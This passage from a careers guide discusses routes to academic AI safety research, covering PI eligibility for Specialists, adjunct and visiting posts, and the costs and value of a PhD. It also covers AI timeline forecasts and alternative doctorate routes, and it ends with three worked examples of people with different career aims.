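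Informal supervision is common in AI safety. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has no doctorate, was senior author on the paper on refusal that began at MATS. He has mentored dozens of junior researchers through MATS, some of them PhD students at the time. Such mentors suggest questions, meet students every week, criticize drafts and become co-authors. This can help a student more than the formal supervisor's advice, especially if the supervisor works on something else.

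An informal mentor can't admit a student to a PhD program, approve a thesis or promise four years of funding. The student still needs a professor who is willing to take formal responsibility for work that someone else is guiding. It helps to settle early who will be an author and whose advice the student should follow when the mentor and professor disagree. The student will also need a reference from the professor later.

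### Professors of the practice, adjuncts and visitors

The title "professor of the practice" isn't always open to experienced researchers without a PhD. In *Clinical and Of the Practice Professorships*, an advert for jobs in computing and data science, Boston University welcomed "practitioners" but required a "PhD degree or equivalent" from all applicants. A research statement was optional, and teaching five courses a year would have left little time to run an AI safety project.

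Other universities have used such titles more freely, as MIT did for Joi Ito. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who left college without a degree, became an adjunct professor at Stanford and taught a widely copied course on starting companies. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whose highest earned degree is a master's, has written extensively about AI and taught public policy at Harvard as an adjunct lecturer. All three were well known before they were hired, unlike a researcher with three good papers and no public reputation.

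An adjunct's powers depend on the university. At many American universities, adjuncts are part-time teachers who are paid by the course and have no lab, office or research budget. At the University of California, a salaried adjunct professor can have automatic PI status, which gives them more authority than a full-time Specialist. A department could in principle give a talented researcher that title so they can apply for grants, but it would have to fund the salary and justify the appointment to the campus. Many departments would find it easier to ask for a PI exception.

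Visiting posts are more useful for meeting collaborators than for building a research group. At San Diego they normally last up to one or two years, with annual reappointment. Visitors need an exception to apply for a grant. If the project would outlast their appointment, they should also name a qualified colleague willing to take it over.

### An example: a Specialist who wants to start a project

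Suppose a researcher has a bachelor's degree, four years of experience and several good papers on interpretability. She is an Assistant Specialist at UC San Diego and wants NSF money for a three-year project on detecting deception in language models. She would need the following approvals:

1. **The head of her lab.** Her salary probably comes from a grant for something else, so she can't simply switch to her own project. The head of the lab has to find time for her to write the proposal and agree to share space and computing.
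2. **Her department chair or the director of her research unit.** If she wants to be PI, one of them has to make the case for an exception and explain why a Specialist should lead the work.
3. **The vice chancellor for research.** San Diego advises people to allow 15 business days for this review. NSF's next target date for computing proposals is February 4, 2027, so she should have the chair's signature by about January 13.
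4. **The office that submits grant proposals.** It checks that she has her exception, then sends the proposal to NSF in the university's name.
5. **NSF.** Its computing programs don't require a doctorate, but the reviewers have to believe that she can do the work.
6. **The university again, as her employer.** Winning a grant doesn't extend her contract. If her appointment ends in the project's second year, the university has to renew it or find another PI.

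If the vice chancellor refuses, the professor who heads the lab could become PI, with her as a co-investigator. The professor would have to take a real part in the project, because San Diego forbids naming a prestigious person as project leader if they will contribute only a nominal amount of time. NSF also lets each person appear on only two proposals to these programs in any 12 months, whether as PI, co-PI or other senior personnel. The proposal for her idea would count toward the professor's limit, and toward hers too if it listed her as senior personnel.

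She could also change her job title first, which would take longer than getting a single exception but would make every later application easier. The university could transfer her to the Project Scientist series if the doctorate requirement were waived, which the divisional dean can do at UC Santa Cruz. UC San Diego would then let her be a co-PI alongside a professor without an exception, and would probably approve her as sole PI while she was an Assistant Project Scientist.

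A Specialist might want PI status even if a professor is happy to lead the project, because the union contract lists eligibility to serve as a PI among the evidence of expertise that can support promotion.

At Santa Cruz, she would probably have to start as a co-investigator or move to another job series because of the campus's rule on Specialists. She could also leave either campus and ask Coefficient Giving to fund her as an individual. She would then not need the university's approval, but she would lose her colleagues, access to the university's computers and probably her health insurance.

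### Moving from research staff to a professorship

The university can move a Specialist without a search into other research jobs and one series for running public programs, but not into a professorship. To become a professor, our Specialist would normally have to apply for an advertised post, though being a PI would strengthen her application.

Robin Milner, one of the computing pioneers without a PhD, held research posts at Swansea and Stanford before becoming a lecturer at Edinburgh. The closest recent case is Nicholas Caputo's move from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative to Johns Hopkins, but Caputo works on law and policy, so the case is weak evidence that an engineer could do the same. There seems to be no documented case of someone moving from a Specialist or research engineer post to a tenure-track professorship in technical AI safety without first earning a PhD.

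## Is a PhD worth doing for a university career in AI safety?

A PhD is worth doing for someone who wants a professorship and would be glad to have spent the years on research even if they never got one. It usually isn't worth doing for someone who wants a research engineering post, because universities pay experienced engineers about as much as research scientists with doctorates. For people who want to influence the field and don't mind who employs them, the answer depends on their other offers and on how soon they expect AI to take over research. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, before anyone applying this winter would finish the first year of a PhD.

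### The case for more PhDs

Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the degree is the best training for research leads. They learn to choose projects by having many ideas and finding out quickly which are bad. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone might get ten results in five years. A good advisor can often spot a dead end in one meeting, so a student who brought an idea every week would get a couple of hundred assessments in the same time. Few students have that many ideas, but even a tenth as many would get them twice as much feedback as working alone.

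Gleave also values the three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more risky research programs. Advisors have a reason to help, since other academics judge them partly by how well their students do. Writing conference papers teaches students to persuade machine learning researchers who have never read LessWrong.

The alternatives seem worse to Gleave for this purpose. Most independent researchers need at least an hour with a mentor every two weeks, and few mentors can spare that much time. Engineers at companies mostly carry out other people's projects. Safety nonprofits often have fixed research plans and fairly junior staff.

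Gleave's claim is narrower than the title suggests, since it allows that a PhD is not the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety. Engineers on a good team learn to run experiments sooner than they would in a PhD, and the degree is of limited use in communications, project management and operations. A job as a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. A PhD also does little to teach students to judge whether a result would make AI safer, unless the people around them care about that.

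These exceptions matter less for someone who wants to become a professor. Professors have to lead research, so Gleave's argument applies more strongly to a professorship than to most jobs in the field.

### Do PhDs train research leads or select them?

Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, observed that most people who choose and lead research projects have PhDs, even at organizations that don't require one. The explanation offered was that PhDs teach skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. (The guide took most of this passage from a career FAQ by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind.)

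Another possible explanation is that PhD programs admit people who were already likely to succeed. According to the same guide, a decent chance of getting into a top-20 program requires roughly a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Someone who manages that as an undergraduate might have become a research lead anyway. A comment on Gleave's post, apparently by Gleave, says the admission process "might be doing a lot of work".

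Employers' rules also explain part of the pattern. In 2022 DeepMind required a PhD for research scientists, whom it expected to lead projects, but not for research engineers. Research experience may matter too, because someone with a PhD has usually done about five more years of research than a recent college graduate.

Some people lead research without a PhD. The guide's author, or Shah, could name ten who were working as research leads and seemed clearly worth funding. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German PhD in AI safety, points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These examples show that people can learn to lead research without a PhD, but not that a PhD wouldn't have helped. The guide suggests that several of the ten might do much better work in five years if they got a PhD.

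The best evidence that a PhD provides useful training is a more specific claim in the comments on Gleave's post. According to the reply, PhD students learn to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report how uncertain the results are. Safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor often lacks these things. If this is right, a PhD does teach useful habits, though a good mentor at a company could teach the same ones in a few months.

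A fair test would compare the research of applicants who narrowly got into good programs with that of applicants who were narrowly rejected, ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety. Selection probably explains a good part of the pattern, but this makes little difference to someone who wants a professorship, since departments require the degree regardless of what it taught.

### What a PhD costs

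An American PhD in computer science usually takes five or six years, and a British one three or four. American departments typically waive tuition and pay about $40,000 to $55,000 a year. Britain's main public funder set a tax-free minimum stipend of £20,780 for 2025–26.

The financial cost of a PhD depends on the job the student gives up. Suppose a student earns $45,000 a year for five years. A research engineer in the middle of Princeton's advertised range earns $132,500 a year, so giving up that job would cost the student $437,500 before tax. But Princeton wants at least four or five years' experience. Giving up CHAI's Assistant Specialist job at Berkeley would cost about $110,000.

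A higher salary afterward may not make up for this. The middle of CHAI's range for a research scientist with a PhD was $140,100, only $7,600 more than the Princeton engineer's pay. At that rate, it would take almost 58 years to earn back the $437,500.

Industry pays much more than universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by matching publication records to the Census Bureau's employment records. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more on AI and closely related topics than on anything else. The table gives annual earnings in 2015 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since then, so $158,000 would be about $220,000 today.

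| AI researchers | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Men, average, 2001–2010 | $99,000 | $120,000 |
| Men, average, 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 |
| Women, average, 2001–2010 | $79,000 | $88,000 |
| Women, average, 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 |
| Top 1%, 2001 | $301,000 | $595,000 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million |

The averages for universities include some PhD students with paid assistantships, so professors earn more than the table suggests. The data also stop in 2021, before the recent boom in AI pay. Zhengqi Gao's *How the EECS Faculty Job Will Change* (2026) says new PhDs in AI can now earn up to $10 million a year, though that must be extremely rare.

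When researchers left universities for good, their earnings rose by 63% compared with those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year. That drop is a risk for anyone who plans to make money at a company first and become a professor later, because a hiring committee will notice the gap in publications.

Akcigit and colleagues don't compare people with and without doctorates, so their figures can't show whether a PhD raises or lowers lifetime pay. The papers students write for an academic career are also useful outside it. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. A student who publishes well but doesn't get a professorship should have good alternatives, at least while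 companies are hiring researchers.

### What can go wrong during a PhD

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* draws on its writer's experience of leaving a PhD after becoming unhappy, unproductive and doubtful that the work mattered. It argues that students spend months alone on a project, then depend on peer-review decisions that are effectively random, and that most of their papers have no effect on the world. It also argues that academics don't see which safety problems are urgent inside AI companies, so they often invent problems and spend years on them.

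Academics also lack computing power and full access to the most advanced models. When a reader asked about this, the author called it a "medium-sized deal". Researchers can often demonstrate an idea on a small model, and work on interpretability or benchmarks needs less computing power. But the author regularly dropped experiment ideas that seemed too expensive to run.

Gleave accepts most of these criticisms, including the notoriously bad mental health of graduate students, but thinks much of the strain comes from open-ended research itself, so independent researchers may be no happier. This is only an impression, and Gleave enjoyed the PhD, with a supportive advisor and savings to live on.

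Some readers of Gleave's post raised the more serious objection that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. The reply was that applicants should read an advisor's papers closely and ask current students hard questions before accepting an offer. That is good advice for all applicants, because a bad advisor can spoil the training and write a weak reference.

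PhD students who want to become professors will face the pressure to publish again before their tenure review, so those who can't stand it during the PhD have reason to doubt that the job would suit them.

People on both sides say that students can leave early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post aimed at people finishing programs such as MATS, says that a PhD doesn't lock anyone in for six years. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says many more students should quit. But the option to quit is less useful to a would-be professor than to someone who could join a company after two years and lose little. A would-be professor who quits has spent time and effort on the doctorate and still can't apply for most posts.

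### Will AI do the research first?

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. It defines this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

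Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends, including how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated, and most of the resulting dates fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

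The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The model was far off in August and could be wrong again, in either direction. The group's forecast dates also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one forecaster's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

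Still, a student who applies this month will start in autumn 2027 and finish an American PhD in about 2032. Gleave says that becoming a research lead takes around five years, and that the plan looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. People who believe the new forecast therefore can't rely on Gleave's argument.

A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose a PhD takes five years, during which the student does *p* times as much useful work as they would have done in a job. Afterward they do *k* times as much as they would have done without the PhD. If AI takes over research in *T* years, the PhD leads to more useful work overall only if

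T > 5(k − p) / (k − 1)

One of Gleave's readers suggested that a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research. If it does, and the student is half as useful during the PhD, then the PhD is worth doing if AI takes more than 6.25 years to arrive. If the PhD makes the person only 50% more useful afterward, the threshold rises to ten years. Students who do good safety research throughout the PhD give up much less useful work, which is a strong reason not to choose an unrelated topic just for the training.

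Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks many students don't apply their beliefs about AI to their own plans. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at MIT, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) described a student who expected human-level AI in about three years but planned to finish a PhD in two years, do a postdoc and then look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein also warned against slow projects, since someone might work hard for two years on a problem that a later model could solve in three days, and recommended fast, targeted work in larger teams. Such work is hard to combine with a dissertation, which has to show independent research.

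Other researchers still advise students to start a PhD. In an advice page titled *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, MIT professor Isola (2026) tells students that this year's research may make next year's AI possible, and that a PhD suits a changing world because they can change topic when the field moves. In *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, Chu (2026) argues that keeping humans "in the loop" is pointless if they no longer understand the research. Chu therefore expects governments and companies to value experts who can direct AI systems and correct their mistakes.

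These are good reasons to want human experts, but they don't show that universities will hire more of them. A society could badly need people who can check AI research and still cut its computer science departments. The argument is stronger for AI safety than for most subjects, because safety researchers already study how people can check what AI systems do. Isola's final reason for doing a PhD is "for the love of the game", which would hold even if the forecasters were right.

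Using AI may also weaken PhD training. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) found AI-generated writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed this year. Graduates who had used it were less likely to go into academic research than others in the same program and year. Using AI may have held back their development as researchers, but students already planning to go into industry may also have put less effort into writing.

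The professor's job could also change. Gao expects tenure to survive the next 20 to 50 years, but thinks research will count for less and service for more, especially in fields such as machine learning where AI can do much of the work. This assumes humans stay in control of AI. For now, publications matter as much as ever, so students have to meet the current standard while preparing for one that may give more weight to service.

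Some advisers put less weight on AI timelines. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that personal fit matters more, though it makes some allowance for very short timelines, which the AI Futures Project now predicts. It also says that before starting a PhD, people should check whether they can get the job they want without one. Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, recommends working on problems that will stay relevant, such as evaluation and safety.

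### Shorter and later routes to a doctorate

Some researchers already have enough papers for a thesis. Many British universities award a PhD by published work, for which the candidate submits a set of related publications and an essay explaining what they contribute as a whole. Examiners then question the candidate, as they would for an ordinary thesis. If a paper has several authors, the candidate has to show who did what. Universities usually want published or peer-reviewed work, so preprints and LessWrong posts may not qualify.

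Eligibility is the main obstacle. Many universities offer this route only to their own staff or graduates, and Cambridge limits it to people who already have a Cambridge degree. A British research engineer who has co-authored several papers could be well placed to take this route, particularly if their university reduces the fee for staff.

In some European countries, students can do a PhD while working for a company. Under France's Cifre program and Denmark's Industrial PhD program, the company employs the student, a university supervises the thesis, and the government pays part of the cost. The student earns a salary and may have better access to AI models and computing power, but is better off agreeing in advance on what the company will let them publish.

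| Route | Typical length | Who usually pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time PhD, United States | Five or six years | Department or advisor's grant | Years of low pay |
| Full-time PhD, Britain | Three or four years | Public funder or university | Less time to publish |
| Part-time PhD, Britain | Six to eight years | Student or employer | Very slow if AI is advancing quickly |
| Company-based PhD, France or Denmark | Three years | Company, with public support | Limits on the topic or publications |
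| PhD by published work, Britain | Under two years, once the papers exist | Candidate, often a few thousand pounds | Restricted eligibility |

Doing a research fellowship first makes it easier to get into a good PhD program, though it doesn't shorten the PhD. A fellowship can lead to a paper and a reference from an established researcher, and it lets people find out whether they like research before committing to years of it. Applying to PhDs takes fairly little time and money. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* estimates that it takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work and costs around $80 per application.

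Nobody seems to have studied how search committees treat these routes. All of them lead to a full doctorate, so any of them should satisfy a job advert that asks for a PhD. But only the conventional full-time PhD has a clear record of leading to tenure-track posts in AI safety. A PhD by published work may also leave the candidate without a reference letter from an advisor who has watched them work for years. A late doctorate has one advantage in Europe, because the eligibility period for an ERC Starting Grant begins later.

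### Three people with different aims

Hannah is 24 and has just finished a MATS fellowship. She has a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at NeurIPS, and she wants to be a professor. She should apply for PhDs now, since many American deadlines fall around December 15. She doesn't have to decide until she has offers, and by then she will know more about where AI is heading. If she starts in 2027, takes five years and does a two-year postdoc, she could become an assistant professor in 2034 and face her tenure review between 2039 and 2043. Nobody knows what a professor's job will involve by then. Her best protection against that uncertainty is a well-regarded department, an advisor who works on safety, and projects that would be useful even if she left halfway through. A British PhD would get her onto the job market a year or two sooner, but with fewer papers.

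Luis has five years' experience as a software engineer and wants to work in a university lab. A PhD would probably cost him more than $400,000 and isn't necessary for the job. 80,000 Hours says that strong engineers can apply right away for jobs in experimental safety research, even without a background in machine learning, though some universities ask for one. He should look for a lab that names its engineers as authors on papers. If he later wants to run his own grants, he could reconsider a PhD, and a British university might award him one for papers he has already helped write.

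Grace has a master's degree and wants to influence how AI develops, whether from a university, a company, a nonprofit or a government. She should apply for jobs and PhDs at the same time and compare the offers, as Gleave recommends. If a strong safety team offers her a job with a good mentor, she should probably take it, especially if she finds the 2027 forecast convincing. If her only alternative is independent research on short grants, a funded PhD with a good advisor is probably better. She should lean further toward the PhD if she hopes to work for a government agency, where credentials tend to matter more, or if she needs a visa to stay in the United States. But if she has a good job offer and a mediocre PhD offer, the job will let her start useful work several months sooner, and she can apply for a better PhD next December.
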